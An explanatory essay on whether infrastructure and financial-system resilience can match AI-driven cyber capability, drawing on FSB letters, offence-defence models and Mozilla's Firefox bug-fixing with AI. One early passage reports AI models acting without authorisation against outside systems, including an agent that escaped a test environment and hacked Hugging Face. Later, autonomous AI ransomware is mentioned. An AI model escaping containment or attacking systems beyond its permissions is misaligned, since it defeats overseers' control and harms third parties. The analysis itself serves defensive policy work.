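# Can the resilience of critical infrastructure keep pace with advances in AI capability?

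## The question and the terms it uses

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm safety, the economy or essential services: power, water, health care, communications, payments. Computers run nearly all of it, so anyone who can break into them can interrupt the service. AI models have been getting better at breaking in. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 about this danger. He wrote that advances in AI capability have to be "matched by resilience and preparedness". Whether they can be depends on facts about attackers, patches and backups, and on what "matched" means, which Bailey's sentence does not define.

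### The letters of August and October 2026

The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. In its press release on the letter, the FSB (2026) describes its job as coordinating national financial authorities and the bodies that write international standards. It cannot give them orders, since its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, according to the opening page of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A letter from the chair is therefore advice, though its recipients have powers of their own.

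Bailey dated the letter 28 August, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and the FSB published it on 31 August, as the ministers gathered in Asheville, North Carolina. It is two pages long (Roland, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, 2026), and only part of it is about AI. Much of the rest covers older worries about fragile government bond markets, opaque private credit, and investors borrowing to buy highly valued shares (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

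A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bailey called the possible effect of such models on cyber risk the most immediate concern. He was ranking only the dangers of frontier AI, and did not place cyber attacks above a market crash. His reason was that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", meaning that attacks could come sooner after a flaw becomes known, hit more targets at once, and cost less to mount. Finance is exposed in a particular way because it depends on confidence and many firms rely on the same few technology suppliers.

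A common provider is a supplier that many operators depend on at once. Its failure can disrupt many of them even without an attack. On 20 October 2026, a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted the payments company Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, along with services at several other institutions. The example comes from the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech that the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, gave in Berlin later that month.

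Bailey's "may" deserves some weight, because Bailey was asking ministers to prepare for something they had seen in accidents but not yet as a wave of attacks. Martin wrote the day after publication that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. By then, models under test at AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute had acted without authorisation against outside systems in a run of incidents. In the best-known incident, which Seers mentions alongside the letter, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

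Bailey (2026) wanted governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models globally. In a passage that the Hindustan Times carried, he wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models. He added that countries differ in their laws, cyber capability and capacity to recover, and that these differences can create vulnerability because shared suppliers carry a disruption across borders.

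ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) quotes at length a more practical list for financial firms, the market infrastructures through which they pay and settle, and technology providers. They should get better at managing vulnerabilities, responding to incidents and recovering from them. They should also plan for simultaneous outages at several firms, or an outage at a supplier they share, and be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding from empty machines without relying on anything the attacker may have touched.

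The requests to control release address the capability side of Bailey's sentence by changing who gets a dangerous model and when, while everything he asked of firms addresses the resilience side.

Bailey (2026) wrote again on 12 October, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, ahead of the ministers' meeting in Bangkok. The new letter lists AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside volatile government bonds and private credit, according to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. It also introduces the final version of the FSB's sound practices for AI adoption, and safe adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. Safe adoption is a different problem from defending against attacks, and the 12 practices mostly concern how a bank governs its own use of AI. One covers cyber risk and another covers outside AI suppliers.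 The FSB's secretary general, John Schindler, described the set as a flexible toolkit, not minimum standards. When the FSB published the draft in June, it said that it had not developed the practices to address risks from frontier models, though some of them would help, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted. Unless that purpose changed in the final version, the October package provides only a small part of what Bailey asked for in August.

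### How an attack unfolds

An attack on an operator often starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities, and some go unnoticed for years. When a researcher reports one, the supplier writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and the flaw receives an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If an attacker finds a flaw before those who could fix it know about it, the flaw is called a zero-day.

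An attacker can't use a vulnerability without an exploit, which is a working method or program for taking advantage of it. Writing one takes skill. Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Disclosure helps defenders, who can patch the vulnerability, but it also helps attackers, who can study the patch to locate it. Machines without the patch therefore become easier to attack once it is released.

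A successful exploit usually gives the attacker access to one machine, but seldom the one they want to disrupt. In the next stage, spread, the attacker collects passwords and looks for connections to other systems to reach it. The target might be a bank's ledger of account balances, or a water company's operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. In the last stage, disruption, the attacker encrypts or wipes data, or shuts down the equipment.

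AI can help an attacker well before any disruption occurs. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, describes frontier models as able to find critical vulnerabilities, develop working exploits and carry out increasingly complex multi-step operations on their own, which reduces the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. Researchers test models' ability to carry out multi-step operations on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. The paper also lists faster discovery of vulnerabilities and better threat detection among the benefits to defenders.

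Defenders can break the chain at several points. Patching removes the flaw before anyone uses it, but it protects only the machines that have the patch, and installing it in a hurry is risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage with no attacker involved. Infosecurity Magazine reports Bailey's warning that more vulnerabilities and faster patching could create new operational problems if firms don't adapt their processes for changing, testing and recovering systems.

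Detection means catching the intruder while they are still spreading through the operator's systems. Containment limits how far they get by cutting connections and shutting off stolen accounts. It works much better if the operator has already separated its networks, so that a password stolen from the billing office doesn't work at a pumping station. If all of that fails, the operator has to recover, which can be very slow. The UK's National Risk Register, as Martin describes it, includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure and restoration takes years, while doubts about account balances set off mass withdrawals.

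### Resilience is not prevention

Resilience is the ability to keep essential services running through an attack or failure, and to restore them quickly. Preparedness is what people do before an attack to build resilience, such as making plans, running exercises, keeping backups, hiring staff and adding spare capacity. The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks* reported that G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyber attacks in October. These exercises are a form of preparedness. They don't stop attacks, but they may show officials that a manual is wrong while there is still time to rewrite it.

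Prevention aims to keep attackers out, and an operator can be good at it but have very little resilience, or the reverse. In the Berlin speech that the FSB published, the speaker said that prevention remains essential but that crisis planners must assume that "at some point, it will fail". He gave the example of an incident that corrupts a bank's data while customers are withdrawing their money, so nobody can say with confidence how much cash the bank has left. The authorities must then decide, without the figures they need, whether the bank is failing. Restarting the machines would not solve this, because a restored service also needs records that people can trust.

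### Three readings of "matched"

Bailey's sentence names no measure, and people who quote it can have quite different tests in mind. Three of them matter most.

1. Speed. Defenders fix and respond faster than attackers act. In the simplest case the time to install a patch everywhere is shorter than the time to exploit, $T_{\text{patch}} < T_{\text{exploit}}$. Where that fails, defenders must at least detect and contain an intruder before the intruder reaches anything critical.
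2. Harm. Expected damage does not rise as models improve. If attackers make $n$ attempts a year, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a success does average damage $L$, then expected yearly harm is $H = n \cdot p \cdot L$. Better models may push up $n$ and $p$, and $H$ stays level only if something else comes down.
3. Service. Essential services return within their impact tolerance, even if break-ins become more common. The impact tolerance is the longest disruption of a service that an operator or its regulator judges bearable, so the test is $T_{\text{restore}} \leq T_{\text{tolerance}}$.

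Financial authorities use more than one of these readings. In their joint statement (FCA, 2026), UK authorities suggest automated defences that work at "comparable speed" to AI-driven attacks, which fits the first reading. The request for bare-metal restoration fits the third, as does the remark by a Bank of England deputy governor, in The Straits Times, that banks can no longer assume their defences are immune.

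The same operator can keep pace under one reading and fall behind under another. For example, a hypothetical water company has set its impact tolerance at 12 hours without tap water. A supplier discloses a flaw in the software that its engineers use to reach pumping stations remotely. Attackers have a working exploit after 2 days, but the company needs 30 days to install the patch because it must test the change and then take each station out of service in turn. On day 9 an intruder gets in and stops the pumps.

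The storage tanks hold enough water for 8 hours. Crews drive out, disconnect the computers and have the pumps running by hand after 11 hours, so the taps are dry for 3 hours. Rebuilding the control system takes another three weeks, but the crews keep running the pumps by hand and most customers notice nothing. The company failed badly on speed, with 30 days against 2, but passed on service, with 3 hours against 12.

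The company's result on harm depends on numbers that neither test contains. Suppose that before the better models arrived, it suffered one such break-in every four years, each costing £2 million, or an average of £0.5 million a year. Since then it has bought bigger tanks and drilled its crews, which cuts the cost per break-in to £0.4 million, but intruders now get in twice a year. Expected harm has therefore risen to £0.8 million a year, even though no customer has waited longer than the company promised.

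A bank that patches every machine within a day but has never rebuilt its ledger starting from empty machines is in the opposite position. It does well on speed, but nobody knows how well it does on service until an attack succeeds.

None of these tests is enough alone. Speed is probably the easiest to measure, but customers do not care how long a patch took. Harm is closest to what a finance minister should want to know, but it is the hardest to estimate, because one rare catastrophe can outweigh years of small losses and the formula needs an average that nobody has observed. Service leaves out damage that restoration cannot undo, such as the theft of customer records. It can also mislead when people apply it to one operator at a time. If the water company's neighbours use the same remote-access software and repair contractors, an attack on all of them at once could turn 11 hours into several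 days, even though each company passed its own exercise. Bailey has asked firms to plan for this kind of simultaneous disruption.

### Four positions

Views on whether resilience can keep pace fall roughly into four camps, and some people belong to more than one. One camp holds that AI shifts the offence-defence balance (the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, given their costs and tools) towards attackers, because it speeds up finding a flaw more than fixing it on every machine. Another expects defenders to gain the lasting advantage, since suppliers can run the same models on their own code and remove flaws before attackers find them. A third argues that break-ins will continue whichever side has the advantage, so operators should focus on limiting the damage and restoring services. The last wants developers or governments to slow or stage the release of the most capable models,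 so that operators have time to prepare.

That final proposal relies on an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a few models and its wide availability. The buffer ends, at the latest, when someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, because anyone can run or alter a model whose parameters are published.

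## The case that attackers gain more than defenders

People who think AI favours attackers don't need to show that attackers are winning today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats the question of which side has the upper hand overall as not very useful, and asks instead whether and how AI will shift the balance. The claim, then, is that if attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, attackers gain more from it. It rests on four premises:

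1. An attacker needs one way into a network, while the defender has to guard all of them.
2. AI makes ways in cheaper to find, for both sides.
3. A defender who has found a flaw still has to test a fix, get approval for it and install it, and those steps run at human speed.
4. Operators spend too little on security, because much of the benefit goes to others.

If they hold, expected harm rises at first, because the improvements that would bring it back down arrive later than the extra attacks.

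### Why attack suits AI

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains why hacking suits current models so well. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. An attack follows a sequence of stages that security specialists documented long ago, whereas many jobs require an AI system to handle open-ended ambiguity. Each stage produces output a model can read, such as a log, an error message or a piece of code, and shows immediately whether the step worked. Models improve fastest with this kind of feedback. According to the bulletin, the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the stages and adapt them to a target with little supervision, which matters more than finding any single exploit.

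Aldasoro and colleagues add that the same properties help defenders, who can use the same reasoning to anticipate and repair intrusions. Some experiments support this. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 attack-and-defence contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while AI attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the service available and prevent every intrusion. Real operators have to do both, so the contests are only weak evidence that defenders lead, though they are decent evidence against a runaway advantage for attackers.

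A better reply to Aldasoro and colleagues' point is that attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) lists defensive tools that attackers can also use. For example, a program that finds flaws in a company's own code can also find them in other people's. Suppose a model's output is right seven times in ten. An attacker can ignore the three failures and try elsewhere. An operator who lets the model patch a payments system unsupervised may break it three times in ten, so a person has to check all ten patches. An unreliable tool is therefore more useful to the attacker, and this gap closes only as models become reliable enough for operators to trust.

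### What an attack costs, and when it pays

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain, starting from first entry, uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. At July 2026 cloud prices, that would cost $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–100 on cheap models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

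Whether an attack is worth making depends on what it brings in. If an attempt costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and pays $V$ when it succeeds, a profit-seeking attacker goes ahead only when $p \cdot V > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{V},$$

which is the condition Guo and colleagues derive in their appendix. For plausible values, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware gang of ten people who make 200 attacks a year, succeed in 6.4% of them and collect $165,000 each time. These are modelling assumptions, though the implied total is of the same order as estimates of worldwide ransom payments. Each attempt brings in $10,560 on average. The table combines these figures with the BIS costs, and its last column supposes that the success rate is ten times lower.

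| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed if the ransom is $165,000 | Smallest ransom worth trying for at 6.4% success | The same at 0.64% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 3.0–6.1% | $78,000–156,000 | $780,000–1.56 million |
| Other frontier models | $1,000–2,000 | 0.6–1.2% | $16,000–31,000 | $156,000–313,000 |
| Cheap models | $50–100 | 0.03–0.06% | $800–1,600 | $7,800–15,600 |

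On these numbers, a small clinic that could pay at most $5,000 is not worth attacking with Mythos Preview, even if the attack might well succeed. With a cheap model, it becomes worth attacking at a success rate of 1–2%. Because the cheap model costs about a hundredth as much, it breaks even at about a hundredth of the success rate, so it can be more profitable to use even if it is much worse at hacking.

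Victims with little money are one group of new targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that users of unusual software are another. Developing an exploit by hand costs about the same whether a thousand organisations run the software or a million do, so attackers have concentrated on widely used products. If an AI agent can cheaply write an exploit for a niche or barely maintained program, the program's users lose the protection they had because few others used it.

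The gang's 200 attacks a year work out at 20 per member. The same model assumes that a Russian security professional earns $30,000 a year, so each attack costs $1,500 in human labour, and a ransom of about $23,000 already makes it worthwhile. Mythos Preview costs more than the people it would replace, and the option in the middle row of the table costs about the same. Only the cheap models clearly make poorer victims worth attacking. However, the bulletin's figure for those models is just a price multiplied by a token count. It matters only if they can finish an attack, and the models the bulletin credits with taking over a whole simulated network are Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

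Still, skilled criminals are scarce, and a gang that uses copies of a model can run hundreds of attempts at once without recruiting anyone. If each attempt costs $5,000, the gang roughly doubles its money on average. At $10,000 per attempt it loses money, because it keeps an average of only $8,448 per attempt after paying about a fifth of each ransom to the ransomware supplier.

Attackers have bottlenecks too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they must choose targets, gain and keep access, and avoid exposing themselves, and that the cost figures it discusses cover model use but not labour or access to targets. In the bottom row of the table, if each attempt still needs $1,500 of human work, including negotiating and laundering the ransom, the smallest worthwhile ransom with a cheap model goes back up to about $25,000, and nearly all the new targets are no longer worth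 attacking.

Zhuo and colleagues would reply that AI takes over this work too. An agent that has broken in can read the victim's documents, find what is most valuable and tailor its demands, which used to cost too much to do for each victim. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, report that the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model came in July 2026. That suggests humans are doing less of the work, but one case doesn't show how profitable such operations are.

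Criminals fear arrest, and governments sometimes restrain hackers on their own territory to avoid a diplomatic crisis. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) expect both restraints to weaken. Investigators identify attackers partly by human habits such as reused code and working hours, and AI agents would leave fewer of these traces. That prediction is uncertain, and Murphy and Stone concede that investigators will develop new methods in time. Restraint also requires attackers to foresee the damage. After the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline led to panic buying across the American South, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

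None of this arithmetic covers states, which attack for espionage or disruption and do not need a ransom to justify the cost.

### One way in, one alarm

If an attacker needs only one way in, its advantage depends heavily on what share of the flaws the defender has fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender fixes 80, and an attacker independently finds 10 of the original 100. The chance that the defender has already fixed all 10 is less than 10%. If the defender fixes 99, the attacker has only a 10% chance of having found the one that remains. Most of the protection therefore comes from the last few fixes. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that shows the same pattern, in which more investment by both sides helps the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

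The example assumes the two sides search independently. Guo and colleagues think randomness in AI models' output may lead attackers and defenders to different flaws in the same program, which would help attackers. But two searches with the same model may well overlap more than two human searches do. In that case, a defender who searches first removes many of the flaws the attacker would have found.

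Once an attacker is inside a network, the odds shift toward the defender, because a single alarm can expose the intruder. If an attack takes 10 steps and each has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, only 35% of intruders reach the end unnoticed. At 25% per step, fewer than 6% do. Murphy and Stone accept much of this objection. They expect defenders who invest enough to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection, because defenders control their own networks and can observe everything on them. The objection also weakens some of the evidence for concern, because the simulated network that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

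Cheap attempts give the other side an answer. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the probability of detecting and blocking an attack, $p_d$, above which attacking stops paying:

$$p_d > 1 - \frac{c_a}{b_a},$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of an attempt and $b_a$ the benefit of a success. With a ransom of $165,000 and attempts that cost $10,000, attackers lose interest once defenders stop 94% of them. If an attempt costs $100, defenders have to stop 99.94%. In a 10-step attack, the chance of an effective alarm at each step has to rise from about 24% to about 52%. A defender who stops 94% is still far better off than one who stops none, but the attempts keep coming.

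Intrusion detection also helps only if it is installed and someone acts on its alarms. Murphy and Stone cite surveys in which many companies had not installed it. False alarms disrupt legitimate work and distract the people who would investigate real ones.

### The steps that still take weeks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between the two sides' tasks as a game. In each round, each side attempts one step, and its AI model determines the chance of success at most steps. The attacker has to detect a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while the defender has to detect the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. During that wait, the attacker can keep attacking unpatched machines and can also use the patch to find the flaw.

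Landolt and colleagues find that giving both sides the same better AI model does not help the defender and can leave it worse off. Their defender sees everything the attacker does, which makes it look stronger than any real defender. But their attacker cares only about doing damage, so their estimate of harm is an upper bound. They also took the capability figures from a panel of language models.

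A simpler calculation explains the result. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find a flaw and write an exploit, and a defender needs 10 days to find the flaw and write a patch, then 20 more to test, approve and install it. The machines are open to attack from day 10 to day 30. If AI makes finding and writing ten times faster for both sides, but the defender's remaining steps still take 20 days, the machines are open from day 1 to day 21. That is still 20 days, so the defender is so far no worse off.

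The trouble is that faster searching also turns up more flaws. If the two sides used to find one such flaw a month and now find ten, the average number open at any moment rises from 0.67 to 6.7, because

$$\text{open flaws} = \text{flaws found per day} \times \text{days each stays open}.$$

The number stays level only if installation also becomes ten times faster. Two mathematical models of the problem seem to disagree because the result depends on whether AI can speed up installation as much as discovery. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that long-run exposure does not change if AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, but grows substantially if only attackers use AI. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats the discovery of flaws and patching as separate parts of defence, and finds that the slower one sets the limit. Speeding up the faster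 one may then achieve little, and an equal speed-up for attackers and defenders need not preserve the balance.

Some of the delay in patching comes from customers' dependence on manufacturers and has little to do with how fast anyone works. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, had a simple fix, and users of the affected web servers and browsers could upgrade quickly. But many manufacturers had built the library into firewalls and industrial control systems, and their customers had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild its product, test it and release an update. According to Murphy and Stone, this took weeks, and it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

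Guo and colleagues expect AI to eventually help by writing tests, correcting configuration errors and spotting conflicts between programs. In 2025 they found no specific work on using AI to deploy fixes, although models were already writing some fixes. If such work appears, this premise weakens more than the others.

### Organisations that lag, and who pays for it

Murphy and Stone think the debate over the balance between attackers and defenders pays too much attention to companies like Google, which will spend whatever they need to on security. They worry more about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite UK government figures showing that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Most of these organisations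 have not suffered for it. On Murphy and Stone's account, attackers have always had enough vulnerable targets but have lacked skilled labour, so a company with nothing special to steal could reasonably expect not to be attacked. Anything that relieves the labour shortage removes this protection, even if the company's defences don't change.

The main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the maintainers of a program it used announced a critical flaw. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in that May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory of systems and automatic patching, but the company had not carried out the recommendations in time.

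AI might have prevented this, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge, since a tool that catalogues every machine on a network would probably have found the forgotten application. Smaller firms also benefit without doing much when their suppliers write safer software. But every company's network is different, so somebody has to fit such tools to it, keep them running and pay for them. Companies with equal access on paper can therefore differ greatly in how much they use the tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that the defensive benefit goes to countries that can access, afford and operate the most capable systems.

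If a break-in costs less than preventing it, these organisations may be sensible to wait for one and spend the money then. Murphy and Stone answer that a wave of attacks would send many firms looking for the same scarce specialists, and that modernisation takes years even when the money is there.

Waiting can also make sense for a company even when it harms everyone else. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread through computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, while the attackers collected only about $250,000. A supplier that skimps on security does not count the harm to patients in its accounts, and patients have little say in what it spends.

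Aldasoro and colleagues apply this reasoning to the search for flaws. Suppose 50 banks use the same software, and finding a dangerous flaw in it would cost £100,000 and save each bank £20,000. The search would save the banks £1 million in total, but no single bank would pay £100,000 to save £20,000. They conclude that authorities should coordinate scanning and information sharing. Of the four premises, this one depends most on policy. If regulators required the spending, or the banks split the bill at £2,000 each, the underinvestment would shrink without any change in AI.

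### How long the advantage might last

Guo and colleagues claim only that attackers will benefit more in the short term. Attackers can adopt a tool while it is still unreliable, well-funded groups will build specialised agents early, and a sudden jump in capability exposes many flaws before anyone can install the fixes. Poorer defenders gain little at this stage. Later, defenders may get new techniques first and use AI to prove mathematically that important programs lack certain kinds of flaw. Flaws may also become harder to find as defenders remove them. Happe and colleagues also expect attackers to gain in the short term and leave the long run open. Neither paper says how many years the short term lasts, which is the main question for an operator that needs several years to replace its systems.

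The best evidence against the argument so far comes from Mosk's study of the large US firms that received Mythos Preview early. Relative to Chinese technology firms without access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and he found no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. This counts against a cruder version of the argument, in which disclosing more flaws necessarily gives attackers more victims. The study does not test equal access, because these firms had the model while the public did not. The firms are also among the strongest in security, and Mosk could not observe whether their customers installed the patches.

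## The case that defenders gain the lasting advantage

People who expect defenders to come out ahead base their case on advantages like those of the large US firms in Mosk's study, which had early access to Mythos Preview and the source code of their own products. A supplier can read code that outsiders often can't see, and it can scan a new version for flaws before its release gives attackers a chance to look. It may also get the best models first, if AI developers decide to give defenders a head start. An attacker's discovery helps only that attacker or whoever buys it, but once users install the supplier's fix, the flaw is gone for every attacker, including any who found it years ago and were saving it.

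People who think defenders gain the lasting advantage can accept much of the case for attackers, including that attackers gain in the short term. The two sides disagree about what happens once searching for flaws becomes so good that few are left to find.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has argued more boldly than most that defenders will gain the advantage. Its April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long benefited from a gap between the flaws machines can find and those only an expert can find. An attacker could put an expert to work for months to find a single flaw, but Mozilla could not afford to do that for every part of the browser. If machines can find whatever an expert would, finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone, and attackers gain little from spending months on a single one.

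### Why better tools help attackers first

The 2019 analysis that Murphy and Stone cite puts the argument in mathematical form. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, calculate how many zero-days the attacker ends up with. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find $A$ and $D$ of them. The attacker can then expect

$$E[S] = \min\{N,A\} \cdot \frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}$$

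zero-days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender has missed. If each side finds any one flaw independently with the same probability $p$, this becomes

$$N p (1-p).$$

The table gives the results for $N = 100$. The last column covers a machine on which nobody installs the fixes, so the attacker can use everything it finds.

| Chance $p$ that a side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if no fix is installed |
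|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 99 |

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, both sides improve equally, yet the attacker's supply of zero-days nearly triples. This happens because the two sides mostly find different flaws in this range, so most of what the attacker finds is usable. Above 0.5, the supply shrinks because the defender's extra finds remove more zero-days than the attacker's extra finds add. Between 0.9 and 0.99, for example, the attacker finds nine more of every 100 flaws, but the number the defender misses falls from ten to one.

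Human searchers were probably far to the left of the peak. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives figures from a model that the security researcher Katie Moussouris was about to present. In the model, attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and by only 0.8% in mature software. If the two sides search independently, the share of the attacker's finds that the defender also has is $p$, so these figures roughly imply that $p$ is below 0.1. Starting from there, both sides would have to improve a lot before equal improvement helped defenders.

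Automated tools may bring the defenders' advantage sooner, because attackers and defenders who use them may find more of the same flaws than human searchers would. If both sides always found the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days at any value of $p$. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

The number of zero-days changes considerably when one side has better tools. If the attacker finds each of $N$ flaws with probability $a$ and the defender with probability $d$, the attacker gets $N a (1-d)$ zero-days. With $N = 100$, an attacker at 0.5 facing a defender at 0.1 gets 45, while an attacker at 0.1 facing a defender at 0.5 gets 5. If the defender doesn't search, the attacker keeps every flaw it finds, which is why Murphy and Stone stress that the result assumes companies invest in defence.

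For the advantage to shift to the defender, the number of software flaws must also be limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software with missiles fired at a ship. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through whether the attacker fires 10 or 1,000. Doubling both sides' stocks doubles the hits, and the defender never catches up unless it can fill the sky with interceptors. The same would be true of software if its supply of flaws were unlimited.

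Even a very thorough defender may not be safe. At $p = 0.99$ the attacker holds one zero-day on average, which still means a 63% chance of holding at least one. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010), a presentation from TU Dresden, accordingly treats software as secure only when defenders have found every flaw, while attackers succeed if any of them finds any flaw. If $e$ flaws remain and each of $n$ attackers has a chance $q$ of hitting any particular one, somebody succeeds with probability

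$$1-(1-eq)^n.$$

If $q = 0.0001$, the chance is 63% with 100 flaws and 100 attackers. Removing 99 of the flaws cuts it to 1%, but it returns to 63% if cheap AI then increases the number of attackers from 100 to 10,000.

### From planted flaws to a real browser

Measuring $p$ requires knowing how many flaws there are to find. The US defence research agency DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems, by planting flaws in real software. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems identified 86% of the planted flaws and 18 previously unknown real ones, in 54 million lines of code and at a cost of about $152 per task.

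If both sides could search that well, they would already be past the peak, and the formula would leave attackers with 12 zero-days per 100 flaws. But 86% probably overstates the rate for natural flaws, since organisers can only plant the kinds they think of. The systems also found 18 real flaws, so they could do more than spot planted ones, but that count doesn't show how many real flaws they missed.

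The largest public account of what followed concerns Firefox. Anthropic and Mozilla first scanned the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. They then used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the method. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had failed because the models read the code and reported too many flaws that did not exist. Mozilla's engineers then built a harness, a program that gives the model tools and instructions to find a bug in a particular file and write a test that triggers it. Suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce are dropped. Many copies run at once on separate virtual machines, each working on one file. The pipeline then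 removes duplicates, and engineers assess the bugs, fix them and ship the fixes.

Zhuo and colleagues similarly recommend that defenders attack their own software to learn what an attacker would find. They would confine the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges and use the findings to train agents that can only defend.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, April's total included 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview (but fixed them in other releases), a third with other models, and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Some of the flaws had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

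Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it assigns that rating based on symptoms such as memory corruption and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

The counts come from Mozilla, which worked with the company that makes the model, but Mozilla published a sample of the bug reports, so outsiders can check that those flaws were real. The jump does not measure the model's effect alone, because Mozilla improved its harness and put far more people on the problem at the same time, with more than 100 contributing code.

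### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Mozilla's April post also argues that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. It reasons that Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that humans find, and had found none that an elite researcher could not have found. Firefox is complex, but its developers designed it in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. If this is right, future models should not uncover flaws that are beyond both today's models and elite researchers.

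In May, Mozilla was more cautious, saying that it had not found all the flaws and that its scans still concentrated on selected parts of the code. Later releases support this. In its advisory for Firefox 154, on 18 August, Mozilla (2026) credited 16 high-severity flaws to people who apparently work elsewhere, including four to a researcher at OpenAI. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that new versions of the two browsers fixed more than 100 flaws between them at the end of September.

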